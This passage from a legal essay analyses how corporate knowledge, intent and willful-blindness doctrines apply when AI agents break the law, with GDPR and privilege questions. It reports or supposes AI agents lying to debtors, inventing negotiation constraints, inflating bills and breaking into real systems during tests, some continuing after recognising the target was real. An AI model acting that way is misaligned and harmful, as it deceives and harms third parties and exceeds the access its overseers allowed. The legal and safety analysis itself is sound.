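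Suppose that no borrower has complained and the only record of the false messages is in the agent's logs, which no employee has opened. The collective knowledge doctrine counts what employees know within the scope of their employment, so the unread logs don't count and the pool lacks one of the two necessary facts. A regulator could answer that the log is the lender's own business record and that anyone could have read it. That shows what the lender should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. Constructive knowledge could be enough for a civil penalty, depending on how long the messages had been going out and how easily someone could have checked them, but it would not establish actual knowledge or intent. If a rule covers recklessness, the enforcer might also argue that the company consciously disregarded an obvious risk by letting software write to thousands of debtors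 without ever reading a sample.

In the third case, the agent's reasoning text records that the statement is false. Before sending a message, the agent writes that no legal case exists but that borrowers pay more when they think one does. If a human debt collector had put that in an email, a prosecutor would have good evidence of both knowledge and intent. The agent's text is much less useful under current doctrine, because courts attribute to a company only the mental states of people, and the agent is not a person. The purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues showed that such text is common.

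As evidence, the text still shows that the lender's own data contradicted the message, so even a brief inspection would have revealed the problem. Once an employee reads it, the employee knows about the contradiction, and so does the lender. But a court should be careful about treating the text as a confession. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, points out that it is often unclear whether a model's reasoning text contributes to its decision or is a by-product. People also misdescribe their motives, but a lawyer can cross-examine them.

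### Whether software can supply the missing mental state

In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025), who practice at the law firm Wiley Rein, think prosecutors will struggle to prove a criminal state of mind when no human had one. They imagine a struggling hospital that uses an AI agent to assign billing codes to treatments and bill the government. The hospital has told the agent to maximize receipts and obey the law. After several months, the agent determines that the hospital needs more money to survive and starts choosing codes that inflate the bills. Health care fraud requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully", and nobody at the hospital did.

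In their other example, a small trading firm's agent has learned from a copy of the US Code that predates 2010, when Congress explicitly outlawed spoofing, which is placing orders intending to cancel them before anyone can trade on them. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it on a large scale. The offense requires only that the offender act knowingly, which means the offender must be aware of the facts but does not have to know the law. A human trader who did the same after reading the same outdated code would therefore be guilty. The people at the firm, however, did not know about the orders. At worst they trained the agent negligently, and negligence is not enough for this crime.

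Peterson and Nolette add that even if a court pretended that an agent could form intent, prosecutors would struggle to prove it, because an agent's decision process is mostly opaque. That point is weaker for an agent that writes out its reasoning, since prosecutors could show the reasoning to a jury, even if experts disagreed about what it meant. Their main argument fairly describes current law on crimes of intent, but their examples depend on nobody noticing the violation for a long time. When a failing hospital's revenue suddenly recovers, its managers want to know why. If one of them finds out and lets the billing continue, the prosecutor has a human defendant with the required state of mind. The gap is therefore widest in the first days of a violation and narrows as people learn of it. Peterson and Nolette also expect enforcers to turn to civil statutes, which typically require less,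 so they do not claim that companies would escape liability altogether.

Diamantis takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he argues that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. He borrows from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a mind can include objects outside the head. In their best-known example, a man with Alzheimer's disease writes everything down in a notebook and uses it to look up a museum's address. They say he already believed the museum was at that address before he looked, just as other people believe things they have not yet recalled. On Diamantis's account, a company likewise remembers and decides through its databases and algorithms. If the law ignores them, a company can reduce its liability by moving decisions from employees to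 software.

Under the theory, the notebook counts as part of the man's memory only if he always carries it, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds in it without checking. The agent's memory of which messages brought in money meets those conditions, because the agent draws on it whenever it writes to a borrower. The theory applies less well to a log that nobody opens, which is more like a notebook in a locked drawer.

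It also leaves open whose mind the software belongs to. The agent works for the lender, but it uses the developer's model and may run on the vendor's computers, so each company could argue that the agent is part of another's mind. Counting the agent's decision to lie as the lender's intent also raises a fairness objection, because the lender could be guilty of fraud on the first day, before any employee knew about the lie. That would be strict liability for one of the more serious federal offenses. Diamantis's worry about evasion seems a good enough reason to attribute an agent's knowledge to a company for a civil penalty, but it is harder to accept as a reason for a fraud conviction, which is supposed to single out people who meant to cheat.

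Perrier tries to make the extended mind measurable. He proposes a score for how well a company can establish a given fact with the systems it has:

score = 1 / (1 + time taken / reference time) × (1 − error rate)

The first part of the score is close to 1 if the answer arrives much faster than the reference time, one half if it takes exactly that long, and close to 0 if it takes far longer. The error rate combines the chances that a search misses the relevant records, that a language model misstates them, and that the final check goes wrong. The company gets the score of its best available method. It counts as knowing the fact if that score passes a threshold, which depends on the stakes and the legal standard. Its knowledge is actual if it ran the search and constructive if it only could have.

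Suppose the lender can check every message its agent has sent against its list of filed cases in ten minutes, with an error rate of 9 percent, and the reference time is an hour. The score is 0.78, above the threshold of 0.7 that Perrier uses in his simulations, so the lender has at least constructive knowledge of the false messages. If an employee had to read them all, taking forty hours and making no mistakes, the score would be about 0.02. This matches the sensible intuition that a company has less excuse for not knowing what is in its logs if it could have checked them quickly.

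However, the score depends heavily on choices such as the reference time. If that is five minutes instead of an hour, the ten-minute search scores only 0.30 and the lender no longer counts as knowing. Perrier also simulated two companies searching the same 62 documents, one with a keyword search and the other with a modern AI system. In the test of actual knowledge, the keyword search found the right documents without error in 5.9 seconds but scored 0.63, below the threshold, while the modern system took 2.06 seconds and scored 0.83. No judge would accept that a company which had found the correct answer did not know it because the search took six seconds. The score works better as evidence of how easily the lender could have checked, which an agency could use to prove implied knowledge in a civil penalty case. It measures access to facts, so it has little bearing on purpose, except where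 a company avoided a quick check because it already suspected the answer.

Gervais and Nay argue that courts have never really examined what anyone was thinking, and that intent is a tool the law uses to assign responsibility. They cite *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have seemed serious to a reasonable buyer. Jurors in criminal cases also infer purpose from behavior, such as whether the defendant changed his method and kept going after a setback.

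Gervais and Nay ran two experiments that show AI agents behaving in that way. In fifty trials, they asked an agent to build a small web server while they introduced problems such as missing software and corrupted settings. The agent often changed its approach and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In a hundred other sessions, pairs of agents negotiated a software license and claimed budget ceilings and cost constraints that nobody had given them. An AI coding tool designed and ran both experiments with little human direction, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Even so, an agent that invents a budget limit to get a better price is acting much like one that invents a lawsuit to collect a debt.

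They suggest five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: how much initiative it has, whether it persists toward a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. In the lender's case, all five favor finding intent. The agent picked its own tactics, pursued its recovery target, wrote messages that borrowers believed, works in ways that are hard to reconstruct, and operates in consumer finance. An agency could use this argument to support a civil penalty.

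For criminal law, however, Gervais and Nay reject attributing intent to the AI system, because punishment presupposes someone who can be blamed. They would instead ask whether the people who deployed it were reckless, meaning that they consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Experiments like theirs make it harder for a deployer to deny that it knew of the risk, which would help a prosecutor if the offense covers recklessness. But wire fraud requires more than recklessness, and a lender that took a foolish chance with its agent did not necessarily intend to defraud anyone. Gervais and Nay are therefore closer to Peterson and Nolette here than their theory of intent suggests.

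### The Hugging Face intrusion

This difficulty arose in practice in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of the company's testing environment and gained access to Hugging Face's servers. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI had developed the models and was running them itself before deployment, so no customer had chosen their task or granted their permissions. That leaves little dispute about how to divide fault among developer, vendor and deployer. The remaining question is what OpenAI knew or intended.

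The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". One of its provisions covers reckless damage, and another requires no particular mental state about the damage, but both require intentional access. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test. Unless one of them also intended the models to enter Hugging Face's servers, a prosecutor has nobody whose intent the law could attribute to the company. This helps explain the doubts about the hacking statutes that Paul Ohm expressed to the Senate.

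A person can intend an intrusion that software carries out automatically. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a graduate student who had released a self-spreading program, or worm, that crashed computers across the early internet. He had not meant to cause the damage, but the court held that it was enough that he had intended the unauthorized access. He had written the worm to guess passwords and exploit security holes in other people's machines. A developer that tells a model to attack a practice target on its own network differs from Morris because it intends an intrusion that it has every right to authorize.

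The broader theories do not fully solve this problem. Pooling what OpenAI's employees knew would not produce an intent that none of them had. Recklessness about containment might describe what went wrong, but the statute requires the access itself to be intentional. If a court adopted Diamantis's view and treated the models' plan as OpenAI's own, the intent element would be satisfied, but a developer would commit a federal crime whenever a model escaped from a test and entered someone else's computer, however carefully the developer had built the test.

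A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), has tried state law instead, suing OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. The complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), relies on a California statute covering anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone or something else to access it. LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

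California's hacking statute fits the facts better than the federal one. "Causes to be accessed" describes a company that sets agents running more naturally than "accesses" does, and California requires knowledge, which is easier to prove than the intent required by the federal statute. LASST also invokes AB 316, which prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents but does not establish that OpenAI had the knowledge the hacking statute requires. AB 316 also refers to AI that harmed "the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is not Hugging Face, whose servers the agents entered. Hugging Face's chief executive said in July that he was not suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

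LASST's case relies on what people at OpenAI knew. It alleges that the company knew hundreds of its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If employees saw this and let the agents continue, the company's knowledge would come from them in the ordinary way, and the court would not need to decide whether an AI agent can know something. OpenAI could still reply that knowing its agents were misbehaving is different from knowing that they were entering another company's computers. Whether that reply succeeds may depend on what the agents' activity records show and which employees had seen them at the time. Hugging Face's chief executive has asked OpenAI to publish the complete records.

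## Is a company safer if it does not test its agent?

Before launch, the lender could run its agent against 200 invented borrowers and read every message. Suppose three of the messages mention a lawsuit that does not exist. People at the lender now know that the agent sometimes lies to collect money, and if they launch it unchanged, the FTC can use the lender's own files to prove they knew. A lender that skipped the trial would have no such files, so a lender's lawyers might question whether to test at all.

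Not testing could make a company safer only under rules that depend on knowledge, such as the one on FTC civil penalties. A false message breaks Section 5 whether or not anyone tested the agent, and under a negligence rule such as the GDPR's, the failure to test is itself evidence of carelessness. Even under a knowledge rule, a lender that finds the fault, repairs it and tests again has little to fear. The case is harder when the repair reduces the fault but doesn't eliminate it. If the repair cuts the rate of false messages from 1.5 percent to 0.1 percent and the agent sends 300 messages a day, the lender launches it knowing that it will send a false threat about every three days.

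### Willful blindness

The law treats a person who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they knew it. The standard test comes from the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent dispute over a deep fryer. Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement* recounts that Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought an SEB fryer and copied everything but its cosmetic features for an American customer. Pentalpha then got a US patent lawyer's opinion that it was free to sell the product, but didn't tell the lawyer it had copied SEB's fryer.

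SEB had to show that Pentalpha knew the sales would infringe a patent. The Court accepted willful blindness in place of knowledge, if Pentalpha believed there was a high probability that a patent covered the fryer and took deliberate action to avoid confirming it. The Court counted withholding information from the lawyer as such an action because it could think of no motive except plausible deniability.

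The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference to a known risk", a standard the Supreme Court rejected (Arner, 2011, *A Summary of the Supreme Court's Global-Tech Appliances*). This standard is weaker because someone can know of a risk without thinking it probable, and can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant. Perkins Coie's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* notes that the Court took the willful blindness doctrine from criminal cases about acting "knowingly" or "willfully", so prosecutors can use it as well as patent owners. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy.

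The Court also distinguished willful blindness from recklessness and negligence. Applied to the lender, the differences look like this:

| State of mind | What managers thought before launch | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | They never considered that the agent might lie, though careful managers would have | Launched it |
| Recklessness | They knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it would lie | Launched it anyway |
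| Willful blindness | They believed it very probable that it would lie | Took a deliberate step to avoid finding out, then launched it |
| Actual knowledge | They had seen it lie and knew that nobody had fixed it | Launched it anyway |

A lender that launches an agent with a known error rate of 0.1 percent is not necessarily reckless, because recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustifiable. If the lender samples messages every day and corrects false ones within hours, it has a fair argument that the risk was justified. It has no such argument if the error rate is 1.5 percent and nobody reads the messages.

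### A lower bar for claims on the government

The False Claims Act, the statute in the SAIC case, counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), pharmacies had reported their full retail prices to Medicare and Medicaid as their "usual and customary" charges while selling to many customers at a discount. There was evidence that the companies believed they should report the discounted prices and had tried to keep regulators from finding out about the discounts. They argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable company could have read it their way. The Supreme Court unanimously held that whether a defendant acted knowingly depends on what it believed when it submitted the claim.

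Suppose the lender claims on a federal loan guarantee and certifies that it has collected lawfully. After *SuperValu*, its lawyers cannot defend it with an interpretation of the collection rules that nobody at the lender held at the time. But managers who honestly never suspected the agent have not acted knowingly, however careless they were.

Managers who did suspect it are more exposed to liability here than under *Global-Tech*. The Supreme Court described deliberate ignorance as being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps to confirm whether it is. A substantial risk can be well below a high probability, and a manager can avoid a step by deciding not to take it. A lender that saw the risk, considered a trial and decided against it would fit that description. It would probably be reckless too, which is enough under this statute.

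### What would show that the lender suspected

Published research is weak evidence that a manager believed there was a high probability of the company's agent misbehaving. Violation rates in the experiments by Li and colleagues, for example, differed widely between models. A manager who read about them would know that agents can misbehave, but would have little reason to think that this one probably does. A developer's results for the exact model the lender bought would be stronger evidence, especially if they covered sales or negotiation. The survey by Staufer and colleagues showed, however, that often nothing has been published about the agent itself.

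Specific warnings are much stronger. Just Security describes two prosecutions that depended on conscious disregard of danger. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, alleging that executives had known of the design flaw and left it in place to save money. The jury acquitted Ford. In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed a neighbor. The dogs had been out of control or threatening on about 30 earlier occasions, people had repeatedly warned her about them, and she had admitted that she could not hold them. Complaints from borrowers about the same invented lawsuit would be similarly specific warnings, as would a message from the vendor saying that its agent had invented lawsuits for another lender.

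The parties could also disagree about which fact has to be highly probable. If 1.5 percent of messages are false, any particular message is almost certainly true, but an agent that sends 300 messages a day has about a 99 percent chance of sending at least one false message on the first day. An agency seeking penalties for a course of conduct would ask whether managers believed the agent was sending false messages at all. A prosecutor who built a fraud charge on one email would have trouble showing that anyone thought that email was probably false.

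The enforcer must also prove that the company took a deliberate step to avoid finding out. Refusing the vendor's test report is close to what Pentalpha did with its lawyer, particularly if the report was free and the lender normally asks suppliers for such documents. Switching off the agent's logs is more ambiguous, because a company may do it to save storage or to keep less personal data. The timing would help to show the reason, since a lender that turns off logging the week after the first complaint will have trouble attributing the decision to storage costs. An order forbidding trials could reflect a tight launch schedule, but if the person who gave it wrote in the same email that a bad result would have to go to the regulator, the enforcer has nearly proved its case.

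In a wire fraud case, a prosecutor can prove willful blindness in place of knowledge that the messages were false, but must also prove a purpose to defraud. Jurors might infer that purpose if managers suspected the messages were false and protected the income they brought in, but could not infer it solely from the managers' avoiding the truth.

### The company that never tested

A lender that launched its agent without testing it, but refused no reports and left its logs on, took no obvious step to stay ignorant. The Seventh Circuit considered similar inaction in *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990). A landlord named Janis had rented a house to gamblers, who ran an illegal betting operation there. The house was close to his route to work, and he could easily have driven past to see what was going on. The court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had told jurors they could find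 willful blindness, even though Janis had merely shown no curiosity and had done nothing to avoid learning the truth.

Perrier argues that fast, inexpensive search should change this, and suggests that a company's decision not to run a query that could have dispelled its ignorance may count as willful ignorance. *Giovannetti* is a difficulty for that view, because driving past the house would also have been fast and inexpensive. The low cost of a check matters mainly as evidence of motive. If a manager suspects a problem and turns down a ten-minute search, expense cannot be the reason. The low cost shows only that the company was careless if nobody thought of the search.

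Not testing therefore protects the lender best when its managers had no suspicions, which is also when they would have had the least reason to fear a test. Even then the protection is narrow, because the FTC can seek a civil penalty based on implied knowledge, and it could plausibly do so against a lender that let software write to thousands of debtors unsupervised. The protection also weakens once the first complaints make managers suspicious, and each day without a check after that looks more deliberate. Meanwhile, the untested agent commits more violations, and the lender cannot use the defenses that some statutes give to companies that test.

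### When managers divide the knowledge

To be willfully blind, the same person must usually both suspect a problem and avoid confirming it. If an engineer at the lender thinks the agent is probably lying, and a finance manager who has never heard this cancels the test to save money, neither is willfully blind. A senior manager could organize the company so that the people who suspect a problem are never the ones who decide whether to investigate it, for example by sending complaints to an outside call center and forbidding it to contact the legal department.

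Alexander Sarch, a legal philosopher at the University of Surrey, proposes that in such cases courts combine what employees know and treat the company as having a guilty mind. The University of Surrey's *Courts may permit companies to be convicted of crimes* describes his example of a company that files a false report with a regulator. Several employees each know part of what would expose the report, but senior managers have deliberately prevented them from sharing it. Sarch would allow courts to combine their knowledge only where prosecutors can show that senior management interfered with the flow of information to escape the law. He is writing about the United Kingdom, where he thinks a 2023 statute that widened corporate criminal liability still leaves this gap.

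The limit answers the D.C. Circuit's main objection to collective knowledge, that pooling employees' knowledge punishes companies for ordinary failures of communication. Sarch's version is therefore easier to defend than the instruction in *Bank of New England*, though it would also be harder to prove. Like the original doctrine, it would not cover evidence that existed only in unread logs.

### Accepting a violation in EU countries

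Many EU countries have a related idea called conditional intent, or *dolus eventualis*. Under it, a person intends a forbidden result if they foresee that their act may cause it and accept that result. In a German case from 1955, two men planned to rob an acquaintance. They thought strangling him unconscious with a leather strap might kill him, so they chose a sandbag instead. When the sandbag failed, they used the strap and he died. The Federal Court of Justice held that they had killed him intentionally, even though they would have preferred him to live.

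Conditional intent requires that a person saw the danger and accepted it, even if the harm was not highly probable and the person took no step to avoid knowledge. A person who saw the danger but seriously trusted that it would not happen was only negligent. It is hard for an outsider to tell acceptance from trust. A manager who says "we'll live with it" when told that the agent might leak customer files has accepted the leak, while one who relied on the vendor's guardrail has not. US law would usually call the first manager reckless.

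The label matters for fraud. In Germany, conditional intent is enough for the deception and the victim's loss, as long as the offender also aimed for an unlawful gain. A manager who foresaw that the agent would lie to German borrowers, and accepted this to bring in more money, could therefore be guilty of fraud there even if they neither arranged nor wanted the lies. The label matters less for the data leak, because an authority can already fine the lender for negligence and intent would mainly increase the fine.

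### Can a regulator obtain the test results?

If a lender tests its agent, the FTC can demand the results in an investigation, and they have no protection if they are ordinary business records. The lender's best chance of withholding them is attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a company's lawyers had sent managers a questionnaire about suspected payments to foreign officials, and the Supreme Court ruled that the tax authorities could not have the answers. But the Court protected only the communications, so the authorities could still ask the managers what had happened.

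That limit matters a great deal for an AI agent. The lender might keep its lawyer's report on the trial private, but the FTC could still ask the engineers under oath how often the agent mentioned lawsuits. The FTC could also test the same agent on invented borrowers of its own.

Having a law firm commission the trial can protect the results from disclosure only if the lender needed the trial for legal reasons. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its lawyers hire the security company Mandiant to investigate. The bank claimed work-product protection, which covers documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered it to hand over Mandiant's report, largely because Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work and would have wanted such a report anyway. The D.C. Circuit applied a looser test to attorney-client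 privilege in 2014, holding that the privilege can cover an internal investigation if legal advice was one of the investigation's significant purposes. A trial that engineers run before every launch to decide whether the product works would probably fail either test.

The lender can also lose the privilege. If it shows a judge the favorable results to prove its care, it cannot withhold the rest. Communications with a lawyer are also not protected if the client used them to further a crime or fraud. In EU competition investigations, advice from a company's in-house lawyers is not privileged.

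Some companies have claimed a separate "self-critical analysis" privilege. A federal trial court in Washington recognized it in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970) for hospital staff meetings that reviewed patients' care, reasoning that doctors would stop criticizing each other if patients' lawyers could read the minutes. The same reasoning applies easily to software testing, but courts have given the privilege little support. In 1992, the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a cruise line's routine pre-accident safety reviews, reasoning that companies have plenty of reasons to conduct them even without the privilege. In *FTC v. TRW* (1980), the D.C. Circuit would not let a credit reporting company use the privilege against the FTC, and observed that courts had consistently rejected it when a government agency sought the documents.

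### The privilege for lenders' self-tests

Congress has given lenders one stronger protection. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and since 1996 it has included a privilege for creditors that test their own compliance. The test can concern any aspect of a credit transaction, and an independent third party may carry it out, according to the statutory text in Counsel Stack's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B. Its *12 CFR Part 1002* lists servicing and collection among the activities the regulation covers, so the privilege can apply to tests of the lender's agent.

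Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, a self-test must be voluntary, its specific purpose must be to measure compliance with ECOA, and it must produce information that the lender could not get from its existing loan files. The usual example is a tester who poses as an applicant. The lender could invent 200 pairs of borrowers with identical debts and incomes, give one in each pair a name common among Hispanic Americans, and compare the repayment terms that the agent offers. The results, analysis and drafts would be privileged, but the lender would still have to disclose that it ran the test, along with the test's date, method and scope.

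In exchange for the privilege, the lender has to act on what it finds. If the results show that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender must identify the probable cause and take steps that are reasonably likely to fix it. It must treat the invented borrowers as if they were real when judging whether a violation occurred, though it owes them no compensation. Correcting the problem does not count as admitting a violation. The lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses any of the results to a borrower, an agency or the public, or uses them as a defense. Once a court has found a violation, or the lender has admitted one, an agency may use the results to set the penalty.

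This arrangement largely solves the dilemma for discrimination. A lender can look for a problem without creating evidence against itself, but it cannot find one and do nothing. The privilege was designed for human testers and loan officers, however, and it leaves several gaps for an AI agent:

- **Other violations.** A test of whether the agent invents lawsuits has nothing to do with ECOA. If the lender uses the same 400 conversations to check for both discrimination and lies, only the part about discrimination qualifies.
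- **Old loan files.** The CFPB's official comments exclude statistical analysis of existing files. Replaying past cases through a scoring model is an obvious way to look for bias, and the lender could not count on the privilege for it.
- **Vendors' tests.** The privilege belongs to creditors. A vendor that tests its product before it has any customers is not testing on a creditor's behalf.
- **Compulsory tests.** Testing that a government authority requires is not voluntary. The tests that Earnest Operations agreed to in its settlement with Massachusetts would probably not qualify, and neither would any that a future statute demanded.
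- **State cases.** The privilege does not apply to a suit brought only under a state's fair lending law.

The gap for state cases matters more as federal enforcement shrinks. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that California's legislature has passed a bill to let the state step up its own enforcement.

A change to Regulation B has also narrowed the privilege in practice. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* explains that since July 21, 2026, the regulation has stated that ECOA does not prohibit practices merely because of their unequal effects. A test qualifies for the privilege only if it measures compliance with ECOA, and on the CFPB's reading, a test for unequal effects no longer does, even though the CFPB deleted only a few words about prospective applicants from the self-test section.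 The matched pairs of borrowers should still qualify because they test whether the agent treats similar people differently.

The change may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued over it on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), the second such challenge according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Winthrop & Weinstine warns banks that a future administration could take a different view and examine past conduct. A lender that looks for unequal effects today might therefore be collecting unprivileged evidence about practices that a later regulator treats as unlawful.

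### When the test itself breaks the rules

Testing an agent can also cause a violation directly. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during exercises that required them to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

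Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. It wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

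In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases, some involving websites run by US government agencies. Claude had submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

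Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company changed its testing after the July disclosure. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a model that is only told it has no access can take that as evidence that everything it reaches is simulated. After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its safeguards.

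*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) argues that no criminal offense squarely fits intrusions like these, because the AI has no guilty mind for the law to attribute to the company. That seems right for Anthropic's early incidents, since its staff believed the environment was closed. The argument would be less convincing for a developer that repeated the mistake now, because that developer would have read several public accounts of how this happens. If it left the network unchecked, a prosecutor could at least argue that it was reckless, under any statute that covers recklessness.

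The episode also shows that by looking for incidents, a company gives up the chance that they will stay undiscovered. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July had not noticed the intrusions, which might never have come to light without Anthropic's own search. Eleven weeks after the first disclosure, the FTC demanded Anthropic's records on security incidents.

The lender's trial carries the same risk on a smaller scale. Section 5 has no exception for experiments, so if the agent tells a real borrower about an invented lawsuit during a trial, the lender has broken the law. A trial that uses real European customers' files could also leak them. The lender should test with fictional borrowers and records, and with an email tool that delivers every message to its own staff.

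## How does EU law attribute a violation to a company?

Under the GDPR, as under EU competition law, an authority can fine a company directly, so a data protection authority can fine the lender for the leaked customer files without finding an employee who leaked them. The authority must still prove that the company was at fault, and no one has fully explained how to do that when software committed the act. Criminal penalties and many administrative ones come from national law, under which enforcers usually still need a human offender.

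### Fining the company directly

The leading case concerned Deutsche Wohnen, a Berlin property company that managed a group with about 163,000 homes. The group stored tenants' proof of identity, tax records and health insurance data in an electronic archive. In 2017 inspectors from the Berlin data protection authority could not establish whether the group still needed the data. The authority asked the company to erase the data, and the company replied that it could not, for technical and legal reasons. In October 2019 the authority fined the company about €14.4 million for an intentional infringement.

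A Berlin court threw out a GDPR fine against Deutsche Wohnen because, under German law, only a human being could commit such an offense, and a company was liable only for offenses by its representatives. On appeal, a higher court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether the GDPR allowed that restriction. In *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), the CJEU ruled that it did not. EU countries may regulate the procedure for imposing a fine, but they may not require the authority to attribute the infringement to an identified person first. A company is liable for infringements by its managers and by anyone else who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf.

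The Court rejected the argument by Germany, Estonia, Norway and the Council of the EU that countries could allow fines without fault, but it set a low standard for fault. An authority can fine a company that "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if the company did not realize it was breaking the GDPR. Management need not have acted or known about the violation. The law firm Clyde & Co's *GDPR fines* (2023) traces this standard to EU antitrust law.

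The law firm Heuking (2023) notes that the Court did not explain how to establish a company's intent or negligence independently of any individual's conduct. This omission matters more for an AI agent than for a clerk who has obviously been careless. An agent is not a person acting on the lender's behalf, but the GDPR's definition of processing includes disclosing data by automated means, and the lender decides why and how the agent uses borrowers' files. When the agent emails those files to an outsider, the lender has disclosed them, so the authority needs no equivalent of respondeat superior.

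Proving fault is harder, and the result may depend on which conduct the authority charges. A sensible authority would base its case on the lender's decision to give an agent complete files and an unrestricted email tool. The lender can fairly say it was unaware of the particular email that leaked the files, but its own staff made the decision about access and could hardly have missed the risk to the data.

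In a case that December about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court held that a leak does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the company or public body responsible for the data must prove that its precautions were appropriate. Records of trials on dummy data would be good evidence, and a lender that never tested its agent would have little evidence to present. That case was a claim for compensation, though. When an authority seeks a fine, the presumption of innocence may place more of the burden of proof on the authority.

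The maximum fine depends on the provision violated. For inadequate security, it is €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For breaching the GDPR's basic principles, which include confidentiality, it is €20 million or 4 percent, whichever is higher. The percentages apply to the whole "undertaking", an economic unit that may consist of several companies. If the lender belongs to a group with revenue of €2 billion, the maximums are €40 million and €80 million. The Court limited this concept to calculating fines, so it does not determine which company is liable.

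### When the vendor handles the data

Under the GDPR, the company that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the lender is normally the controller and the vendor is its processor. If the lender runs the software itself and the vendor never handles the data, the vendor is neither.

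The main judgment on responsibility for processors came on the same day as *Deutsche Wohnen*. In March 2020, Lithuania's health minister told the national public health centre to acquire an app for monitoring people exposed to COVID-19. The centre chose a company to build it, and the centre's employees emailed the company about the questions the app should ask. Over the next two months, 3,802 people entered their data in the app. The centre never bought it, citing a lack of money, but the data protection inspectorate fined the centre.

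In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras prie Sveikatos apsaugos ministerijos* (2023), the CJEU held that a public health centre could be a controller because it had taken part in deciding an app's purposes and means, even though it had handled no data itself and had never agreed to the app's release. The centre could have avoided this responsibility by expressly objecting before the release.

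Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, reads this judgment as the Court's first on responsibility for the use of personal data by AI tools, while acknowledging that it never mentions artificial intelligence. This reading is an extrapolation, since the app the Court described collected answers to questions and did not choose its own actions. But the Court's reasoning suggests that a lender cannot avoid being the controller by leaving the technical details to its vendor.

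The Court also held that an authority can fine a controller for what its processor does on its behalf, with three exceptions. The controller is not liable if the processor used the data for its own purposes, departed from the framework or detailed arrangements the controller had set, or acted in a way that nobody could reasonably think the controller had consented to. In those situations the processor becomes a controller and is liable itself.

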